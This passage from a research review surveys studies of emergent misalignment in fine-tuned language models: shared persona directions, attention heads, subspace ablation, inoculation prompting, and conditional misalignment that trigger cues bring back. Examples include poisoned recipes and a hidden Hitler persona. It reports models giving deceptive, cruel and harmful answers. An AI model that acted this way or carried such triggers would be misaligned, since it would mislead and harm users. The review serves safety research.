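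In ordinary text, one notable feature was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, although some were incoherent or ended abruptly. Subtracting it from misaligned models nearly eliminated the misalignment in those trained on insecure code but reduced it less in those trained on bad legal information. This difference suggests that the misalignment has more than one cause.

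In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found several such features in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened others related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the characters come from pretraining, but also suggests that more than one is involved.

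### Whether separately trained models share a direction

If different kinds of harmful training strengthen the same cause, researchers should find the same direction in each of the resulting models. They compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues in which most of these similarities were above 0.8. On a related index, Nadaf found a value of 0.90 among models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the model.

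However, in all three of those datasets, people ask for advice. Li and colleagues compared them with insecure code. In one model, the medical direction had a similarity of 0.77 to the financial direction but −0.04 to the insecure-code direction. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Even rewriting the same bad medical advice as computer code gave a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the original one.

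They also found that misalignment spreads unevenly. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for 822 test prompts were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave less evil answers to prompts that were farther away, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. They calculated this after averaging the answers to groups of up to 20 prompts, so single answers would be harder to predict. When they told a model to act evil, distance made no difference. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to an evil persona. The result rules out a complete switch that works the same way everywhere, but a persona could still be a common cause if its influence were stronger in some contexts.

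Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, think the directions are partly shared. They point out that activations vary much more along some axes than others, whatever the text is about, and that this can make unrelated directions look alike. After they corrected for this, the similarity between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest remaining similarity, 0.27, was between the insecure-code and medical-advice directions. For comparison, the insecure-code directions from repeated training runs had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another.

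The two teams therefore disagree about which directions are most alike, probably in part because only Drake and Eberstadt made this correction. But both results are evidence against the idea that all harmful training equally strengthens a single cause.

Even a partly shared direction can affect another model. Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining with the first. About 2.8% of the second model's answers were then misaligned, compared with 1.1% after they added a random direction. The effect is small, and one of their four training runs produced too few misaligned answers to define a direction.

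#### Shared attention heads

Two models could have similar directions but produce them in different ways. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, therefore looked for the attention heads responsible, the components that carry information from one place in a text to another. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model on medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 heads by how much each pushed the activations toward misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

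They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one copy to another, those outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the receiving copy's own heads on how strongly it preferred bad answers to good ones.

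These results make it more likely that the three kinds of training work through some of the same parts of the model. But the final tests used only nine prompts, and the data were again all advice. The copies also started from the same model, and these heads may be important in that model for giving any kind of advice. Repeating the test with insecure code would show whether the overlap extends beyond advice.

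### Removing a direction during training

A direction found in a misaligned model might be a result of the training rather than a cause of the misalignment. Nadaf avoided this problem by finding the candidate cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave four directions for each of four subjects, and each set of four directions forms a subspace. These subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would.

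Removing the subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. The more strongly Nadaf added the original subspace to the untouched model, the more misaligned answers the model produced, up to 45.4%.

This result fits a common cause, but it also fits a network of direct links between behaviors. The model also failed to learn the harmful behavior in its training examples, so that behavior couldn't have changed the others. Its score for the behavior fell from 0.90 to zero, though the score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result and isn't independent evidence of what the model learned. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to remove the subspace, confirm that the model still learned the behavior in its training examples, and then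 check whether its other behaviors changed.

Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only about 36% of its misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt found something similar with a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own direction from a group of layers cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, and removing it from all layers cut them to 3% but made the answers less coherent. Either the misalignment also depends on something else in the model, or these methods don't completely remove the direction's influence.

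#### Blocking changes to the weights

Nadaf also tried blocking the subspace in the weight gradient, the list of changes that each training step would make to the model's weights. This stopped training from adjusting certain weights to write directly into the subspace. The block had almost no effect on misalignment, as 26.6% of answers were misaligned with it and 26.7% without it.

One possible reason is that training changed the output of earlier layers, and weights that already wrote into the subspace carried that change into it. The change would then appear in the subspace even though training made it elsewhere. But the comparison is imperfect, because the experiment on activations trained seven kinds of weights and this one trained only two.

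#### Different effects of different training methods

Drake and Eberstadt compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, which takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. After training on insecure code, a model with 32 billion weights gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% of the time with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also moved the model's activations slightly away from the misalignment direction.

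As Drake and Eberstadt raised the LoRA rank from 1 to 64, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, while insecure code rose, though unevenly, from 1.4% to 5.4%. If writing insecure code directly caused the other behaviors, misaligned answers should have risen too. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank LoRA has too little capacity to learn a new skill, so training relies on a misaligned persona the model already has, while a higher-rank LoRA can learn the skill without the persona. The pattern did not appear in two smaller models, and training on bad medical advice caused misalignment in about 22% of answers even with full fine-tuning.

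Steering a model away from the direction during training can also backfire. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it raised the share of misaligned answers from 24% to 50%, while random steering lowered it somewhat. Training apparently compensated by strengthening the direction. Other researchers use the same effect in reverse, adding a trait's direction during training to keep the model from acquiring that trait.

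### Lost distinctions between personas

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training may also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and answer 30 moral questions on a scale ten times as each character. The original GPT-4o chose either end of the scale in 19% of its answers, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

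Training on insecure code also made the characters less consistent. A measure of how stable a character's answers were fell by 75% on average across four models. It also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the drop was not specific to harmful data. Scores on a test of general knowledge did not clearly fall after the insecure-code training.

Inside one model, Costa and Vicente estimated how many directions distinguish 1,000 characters. They used the participation ratio,

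(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variation between characters along one direction. Four directions with equal variation give 4, while variations of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give only 100/52 = 1.9. In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure-code training than in the original model, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than after secure-code training. Across all layers, the average difference between the two trainings was only about half a point.

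Selecting a bad character would change the level of a common cause, while collapse would change how traits are related. If a model can no longer represent someone who is blunt but kind, bluntness and unkindness will start to go together even if neither affects the other. Both changes could happen in the same model. Costa and Vicente suggest adding a training goal that keeps role-play answers the same as in the original model. If the misalignment still appeared with this goal added, collapse would not be necessary for it.

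### Drift toward the pretrained model

Harmful fine-tuning might also just undo earlier safety training, much like the drift that Hunter and colleagues found. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the harmlessness scores of misaligned models with those of the pretrained model, question by question. The scores correlated at about 0.30, so the pretrained model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned models' scores across questions. Average harmlessness usually differed too.

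Drake and Eberstadt tested drift more directly by separately measuring movement toward the pretrained model and toward misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code and on insecure code moved the assistant model about equally far toward the pretrained model. Only LoRA training on insecure code also moved it toward misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that insecure code can also cause misalignment in a pretrained model, which has no safety training to lose. Drift is therefore common, but it doesn't explain why harmful examples have effects that harmless ones don't.

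### A cause, a relay or a summary

A direction that changes many behaviors might only combine separate causes. Suppose a model has one direction for flattery, (1, 0), and another for cruelty, (0, 1), and harmful training strengthens both equally. A researcher who subtracts the activations for good answers from those for bad ones will find the direction (0.71, 0.71). Adding this direction makes the model both more flattering and more cruel, even though it has no internal link between the two.

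Researchers could check this by adding parts of the direction separately. In this example, adding only (1, 0) would increase flattery and leave cruelty unchanged. If both behaviors depended on a single direction, any addition that changed one would change the other in a fixed proportion. The individual features that Vetter and colleagues steered would be good candidates for this test, if researchers scored each behavior separately.

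A direction could also be a relay, passing on an influence from somewhere else. In the persona selection model, evidence about the speaker might strengthen a direction that then affects many traits. The direction would still be a common cause of those traits, but removing it would leave in place whatever had strengthened it. Nadaf's failed attempt to block changes to the weights fits this description. So does another finding by Drake and Eberstadt, that steering toward the direction during training on insecure code produced no more misalignment than random steering.

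In a network, an internal direction could even relay the effect of one behavior on another. A model reads its own earlier words as it writes, and Marks and colleagues note that people can often get a harmful answer by supplying a compliant opening. A cruel first sentence might similarly strengthen a misalignment direction and make a lie more likely in the next sentence. Researchers could test this by inserting the cruel sentence into the original model's answer and counting the lies that follow, once with the direction free to change and once with it held at its usual level. If lies became more common only when the direction was free to change, the direction would be relaying a direct effect of cruelty on lying. If they became more common either way, there would have to be another route. If they didn't become more common in either case, cruelty and lying would more likely share an earlier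 cause.

None of this is possible with a single misalignment score, the main measure in most of these studies. Researchers would have to score deception, cruelty, flattery and other behaviors separately, after steering and after several kinds of harmful training, and compare the proportions.

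## Attempts to change one model behavior alone

Hunter and colleagues measured how training for one trait affects other traits. Other researchers have tried to change one behavior without affecting the rest.

### Adapters for the five domains

*Persona Cartography* (2026) describes how researchers tried to control each of the five personality domains separately. They trained two adapters for each domain, one to raise the trait and one to lower it. An adapter is a small set of changes to a model's weights that a developer can add or remove. The researchers ran most of their tests on the small model Llama-3.1-8B and a shorter set on five other models.

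The researchers designed the training data to isolate each trait. They described a character who was high or low in one domain and average in the other four. Another language model then wrote pairs of answers, one as that character and one as the opposite character. Training made the in-character answers more likely and the opposite answers less likely.

In Llama, each of the ten adapters changed its own trait more than any other, but it changed the others too. Mixed cues in the sample answers may explain some of the changes in the other traits, as in Hunter and colleagues' experiments.

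Researchers can multiply an adapter's weight changes by a number or add them to those of another adapter:

new weights = old weights + a × (first adapter) + b × (second adapter).

Giving an adapter a negative weight reverses its effect. When the researchers combined an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion, each of those traits ended up close to the level its own adapter would have produced alone. The effects on the other three Big Five traits were harder to predict.

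This near-additivity is useful to developers, but both explanations predict it as long as effects are linear. If one round of training raises a shared cause by 0.5 and another raises it by 0.2, together they raise it by 0.7. In the worked network, a one-unit push on party-going raises cheerfulness by 0.48, a one-unit push on talkativeness raises it by 0.22, and both pushes together raise it by 0.70.

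The effects of separate changes may not add up in general, either. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unfinished draft, describes a replication in another small model. Eight of ten adapters changed their own trait the most. But when the researchers mixed changes to several domains, the results typically differed from the additive prediction by 53% of its size, more than scoring noise would explain.

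#### A control that wasn't neutral

*Persona Cartography* also includes a control adapter, trained using a character who was average in all five domains. It still changed the model's behavior. In one test, a user wrongly told the model that it had made a mistake. The control changed how often the model apologized almost as much as the adapter for higher agreeableness did. Much of the apparent effect of agreeableness on needless apologies could therefore be drift.

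They also looked for traits that human questionnaires might miss. Llama took part in 2,500 conversations with simulated users and answered 72 two-choice questions after each one. A factor analysis of the answers produced four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (care about claiming to know things). A conversation can be a common cause of the answers that follow it. For example, a rude user might affect both the model's tone and its initiative.

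The researchers then trained adapters to raise and lower initiative, and both of them reduced epistemic caution. If caution simply depended on initiative, or if both had a common cause, opposite changes in initiative should have moved caution in opposite directions. Suppose the raising adapter changes another trait by u and an equally strong lowering adapter changes it by d. Then

spillover = (u − d)/2 and drift = (u + d)/2.

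If caution fell by 0.5 with the first adapter and 0.3 with the second (invented numbers), the spillover would be −0.1 and the drift −0.4. Most of the apparent link between initiative and caution would then come from drift, which is unrelated to initiative.

#### Setting all five traits at once

In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) trained three models to match target levels from 0 to 100 on all five domains. They didn't separately report how the other four traits changed when they varied one, but they tested random profiles, which often combined a high level of one trait with a low level of another. On questionnaires the models had not seen in training, the typical error was 8.9 to 12.4 points, compared with 28.9 for always answering 50.

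If the traits were strongly and unavoidably linked, the errors could not have been so small. However, the models had practiced matching target profiles on other personality questionnaires, so they may only have learned to describe themselves as having five independent traits. In the conversations, judges rated only one trait at a time.

### Adding a trait's direction during training

Developers also want to prevent models from picking up traits as a side effect of training. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to do this using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. The researchers found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two small models. Training on math answers that contained mistakes increased all three traits.

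Subtracting the vectors after training reversed these changes but made the models less capable. Adding them during training worked better. In Anthropic's experiments, this limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on a test of general knowledge. It works because training changes the weights only as much as is needed to fit the training answers. Suppose fitting those answers requires moving the activations 3 units along the evil direction. Normally, training changes the weights to supply all 3 units. If the researchers add 2 units during training, the weights have to supply only 1, and only that 1 remains when the researchers stop adding theirs.

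The method requires knowing which trait to add, and persona vectors don't always predict the effects of training well enough to identify it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on false versions of 12 facts. For each fact, one set of training examples came from a model told to assert the false claim, and the other from a model given a description of a world in which the claim was true. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two sets looked much the same along eight persona vectors.

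The misalignment was worst when the trained model asserted the false claim while its activations still favored the true one. A shared cause could be a character who knowingly says false things and would probably behave badly in other ways too. When the training text makes the claim believable, the model can learn it without becoming that character.

### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting uses words for much the same purpose. The developer instructs the model in the training examples to show the unwanted behavior, and leaves that instruction out when people use the model. Two teams introduced the method independently in 2025.

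In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried the method on two behaviors with no natural connection. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they instead added an instruction to use capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

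In that experiment, only the training examples linked the two habits. Emergent misalignment is a harder test, because the link between insecure code and other bad behavior comes from the model rather than the examples. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unusual tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each set normally caused some broad misalignment, but much less when the instruction was added. The models still learned the narrow behavior and showed it when the instruction was removed.

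This is close to the comparison that Nadaf's experiment could not provide, because the model there never learned the harmful behavior. If learning to write insecure code directly caused the other bad behaviors, the inoculated models should have had them too, but under ordinary prompts they mostly didn't. This favors a shared cause that training normally strengthens but does not strengthen when the model is inoculated.

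#### Why the instruction reduces learning

Both teams think that inoculation works because the model has less to learn. Consider a choice between two answers. If p is the probability that the model already gives to the answer in the training data, the pressure to prefer that answer more strongly is

1 − p.

Suppose a model uses capitals 1% of the time without an instruction and 95% of the time with one. The pressure is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about a twentieth as much.

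Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found support for this in four sets of experiments. Instructions that more strongly produced the unwanted behavior in the original model usually worked better as inoculations, though the relationship was noisy. In one experiment, the training data contained only math problems for which the user's own guess was correct. Inoculation let the model learn the math without also learning to agree with wrong guesses. But in some cases inoculation caused spillover of its own by making models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

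The content of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues prevented training on insecure code from causing misalignment by using a prompt stating that the model's code often had a subtle error. A very similar prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a similar test that replaced the instruction during training with an adapter that had the unwanted trait. This adapter suppressed the trait best, while a random adapter of the same size did about as badly as ordinary training. An adapter for an unrelated trait helped somewhat, which suggests that reduced learning doesn't fully explain the effect. The model may also have tied what it learned to the adapter's presence.

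### Penalizing changes outside the task

Developers can also penalize a model for changing its answers to unrelated questions. Training then minimizes

error on the task + β × Σ p log(p/q),

where q is the original model's probability for each possible answer to an unrelated question, p is the trained model's probability for the same answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gives an honest answer 99% of the time and the trained model does so 90% of the time, the sum is about 0.14. If nothing has changed, it is zero.

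In a 2026 study, Soligo and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to train models that behaved badly on one subject without becoming broadly misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found different internal directions for narrow and broad misalignment, and that models learned the broad one by default. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, the study's explanation is that the training procedure finds the broad solution more easily.

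An invented example shows how training on one behavior could change others. Suppose a model can learn to give bad medical advice through changes to its general persona and to a rule about medicine. Each unit of change in the persona makes the advice worse by 3 units, and each unit of change in the rule makes it worse by 1 unit. Training changes each in proportion to its effect, so the persona changes three times as fast as the rule. To make the advice worse by 3 units, training changes the persona by 0.9 and the rule by 0.3, since 3 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 3. The change in the persona produces nine-tenths of the effect, and it also affects the model's answers on every other subject.

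A strong penalty on other subjects would keep the persona from changing, so the rule would have to change by 3 units. This narrow solution exists, but it requires about three times as much total change.

The study's result therefore fits a common cause that is already in the model and easy to change. It would also fit a network in which training can easily change one central behavior that affects many others. In both cases, the model would learn the narrow behavior alone only if something prevented the broader change, which is easier to learn.

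### Misalignment that returns with a cue

A behavior that seems to be gone may still appear in situations the developer didn't test. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They trained models on harmful data using methods that seem to prevent broad misalignment, then added cues from the training data to the usual test questions.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish dishes contained poison, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

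The table shows similar results from their other experiments. The figures are the share of misaligned answers.

| Training | Cue in the test | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 on the same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.4% |
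| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | A request for teaching materials | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row weakens the evidence from the control experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training on insecure code seemed harmless if the user had asked for it. In GPT-4.1, the request apparently didn't prevent all the misalignment, but made it depend on similar requests. GPT-4o showed only 0.3% misalignment with the same cue, so the original conclusion is better supported for that model. Training on ordinary conversations afterward also reduced misalignment much more than mixing them into the training data, leaving very little even with the cue.

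#### Triggers after inoculation

Inoculated models can have even stronger triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When later questions used that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated these claims in most training runs. But when the researchers included the same instruction during testing, the models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often had this effect.

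A prompt's activations predict whether it will be a trigger better than its wording does. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested a small model that they had inoculated against five kinds of bad advice. It gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Because that prompt was an instruction to be evil, some of the increase may just be obedience. Across many other prompts, the more similar a prompt's activations were to those from the inoculated training examples, the more misalignment it produced, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.67 for similarity in the meaning of the text.

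The difference was larger in an experiment on capital letters. Similarity in activations predicted which prompts would bring the capitals back (0.90), but similarity in text did not (−0.24). Kwon and colleagues note that these are only correlations. Researchers could test whether the activations are the cause by changing them directly while keeping the prompt the same.

Some kinds of training make the inoculation prompt a weaker trigger for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against telling obvious lies. When later given the inoculation prompt, it produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In another model, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. This may partly explain why inoculation works well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning,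 where models learn from their own answers and reason before answering. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that it reduced misalignment there by 75% to 90%, but they tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so they could have missed this kind of trigger.

#### What stays together

When a cue brings the misalignment back, the model shows a broad range of bad behavior, including harmful advice, extreme views and deception on subjects unrelated to the training data. Inoculation and data mixing therefore make the whole group of behaviors depend on the context, but don't seem to separate them from one another. This fits both a persona that only some prompts activate and a network in which a cue sets off one behavior and the others follow.

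Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring the misalignment back. This weakens the earlier evidence against a direct link, which was that inoculated models wrote insecure code without seeming misaligned. The code and the other behaviors may still be linked in contexts that resemble the training data.

Wanted traits can also become conditional on the training prompt. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven inoculation experiments in which what models learned depended partly on that prompt. Restoring the wanted trait under ordinary prompts can also restore more of the unwanted one. So some apparent selective learning may be a general failure of the training to carry over to new prompts.

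### Why breaking a link doesn't explain it

Suppose a developer raises party-going by one unit without changing talkativeness or cheerfulness. Three different changes could produce the same final scores. If extraversion is a common cause of all three behaviors, the training may have raised only the part of party-going that extraversion doesn't explain. In the worked network, the training could have lowered talkativeness by 0.56 and cheerfulness by 0.357, exactly canceling the direct effects of party-going, or it could have removed the links that carry those effects.

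Success therefore shows only that one behavior can change without the other. The two may still share a cause, just as the flu can cause both a fever and a cough even though aspirin lowers only the fever. Failure is just as ambiguous, because the behaviors may have changed together due to mixed cues in the training examples, drift, or a training procedure in which changing both was easier than changing one.

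A second intervention could show whether training removed the connection between two traits or only worked around it. Suppose a developer has made a model more honest without making it colder. A researcher could then raise honesty in both the trained model and the original by another method, such as a system prompt. If warmth falls only in the original, the training probably removed or weakened whatever connected the two traits. If warmth falls equally in both, the connection is still there.

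To identify the connection, researchers would have to find the part of the model that the training changed and make the same change in the original model. If honesty training then no longer affected warmth, that part probably linked the two traits. Researchers could then strengthen or weaken it while holding the model's honesty fixed. If warmth still changed, the part would be affecting warmth without going through honesty, as a common cause would.
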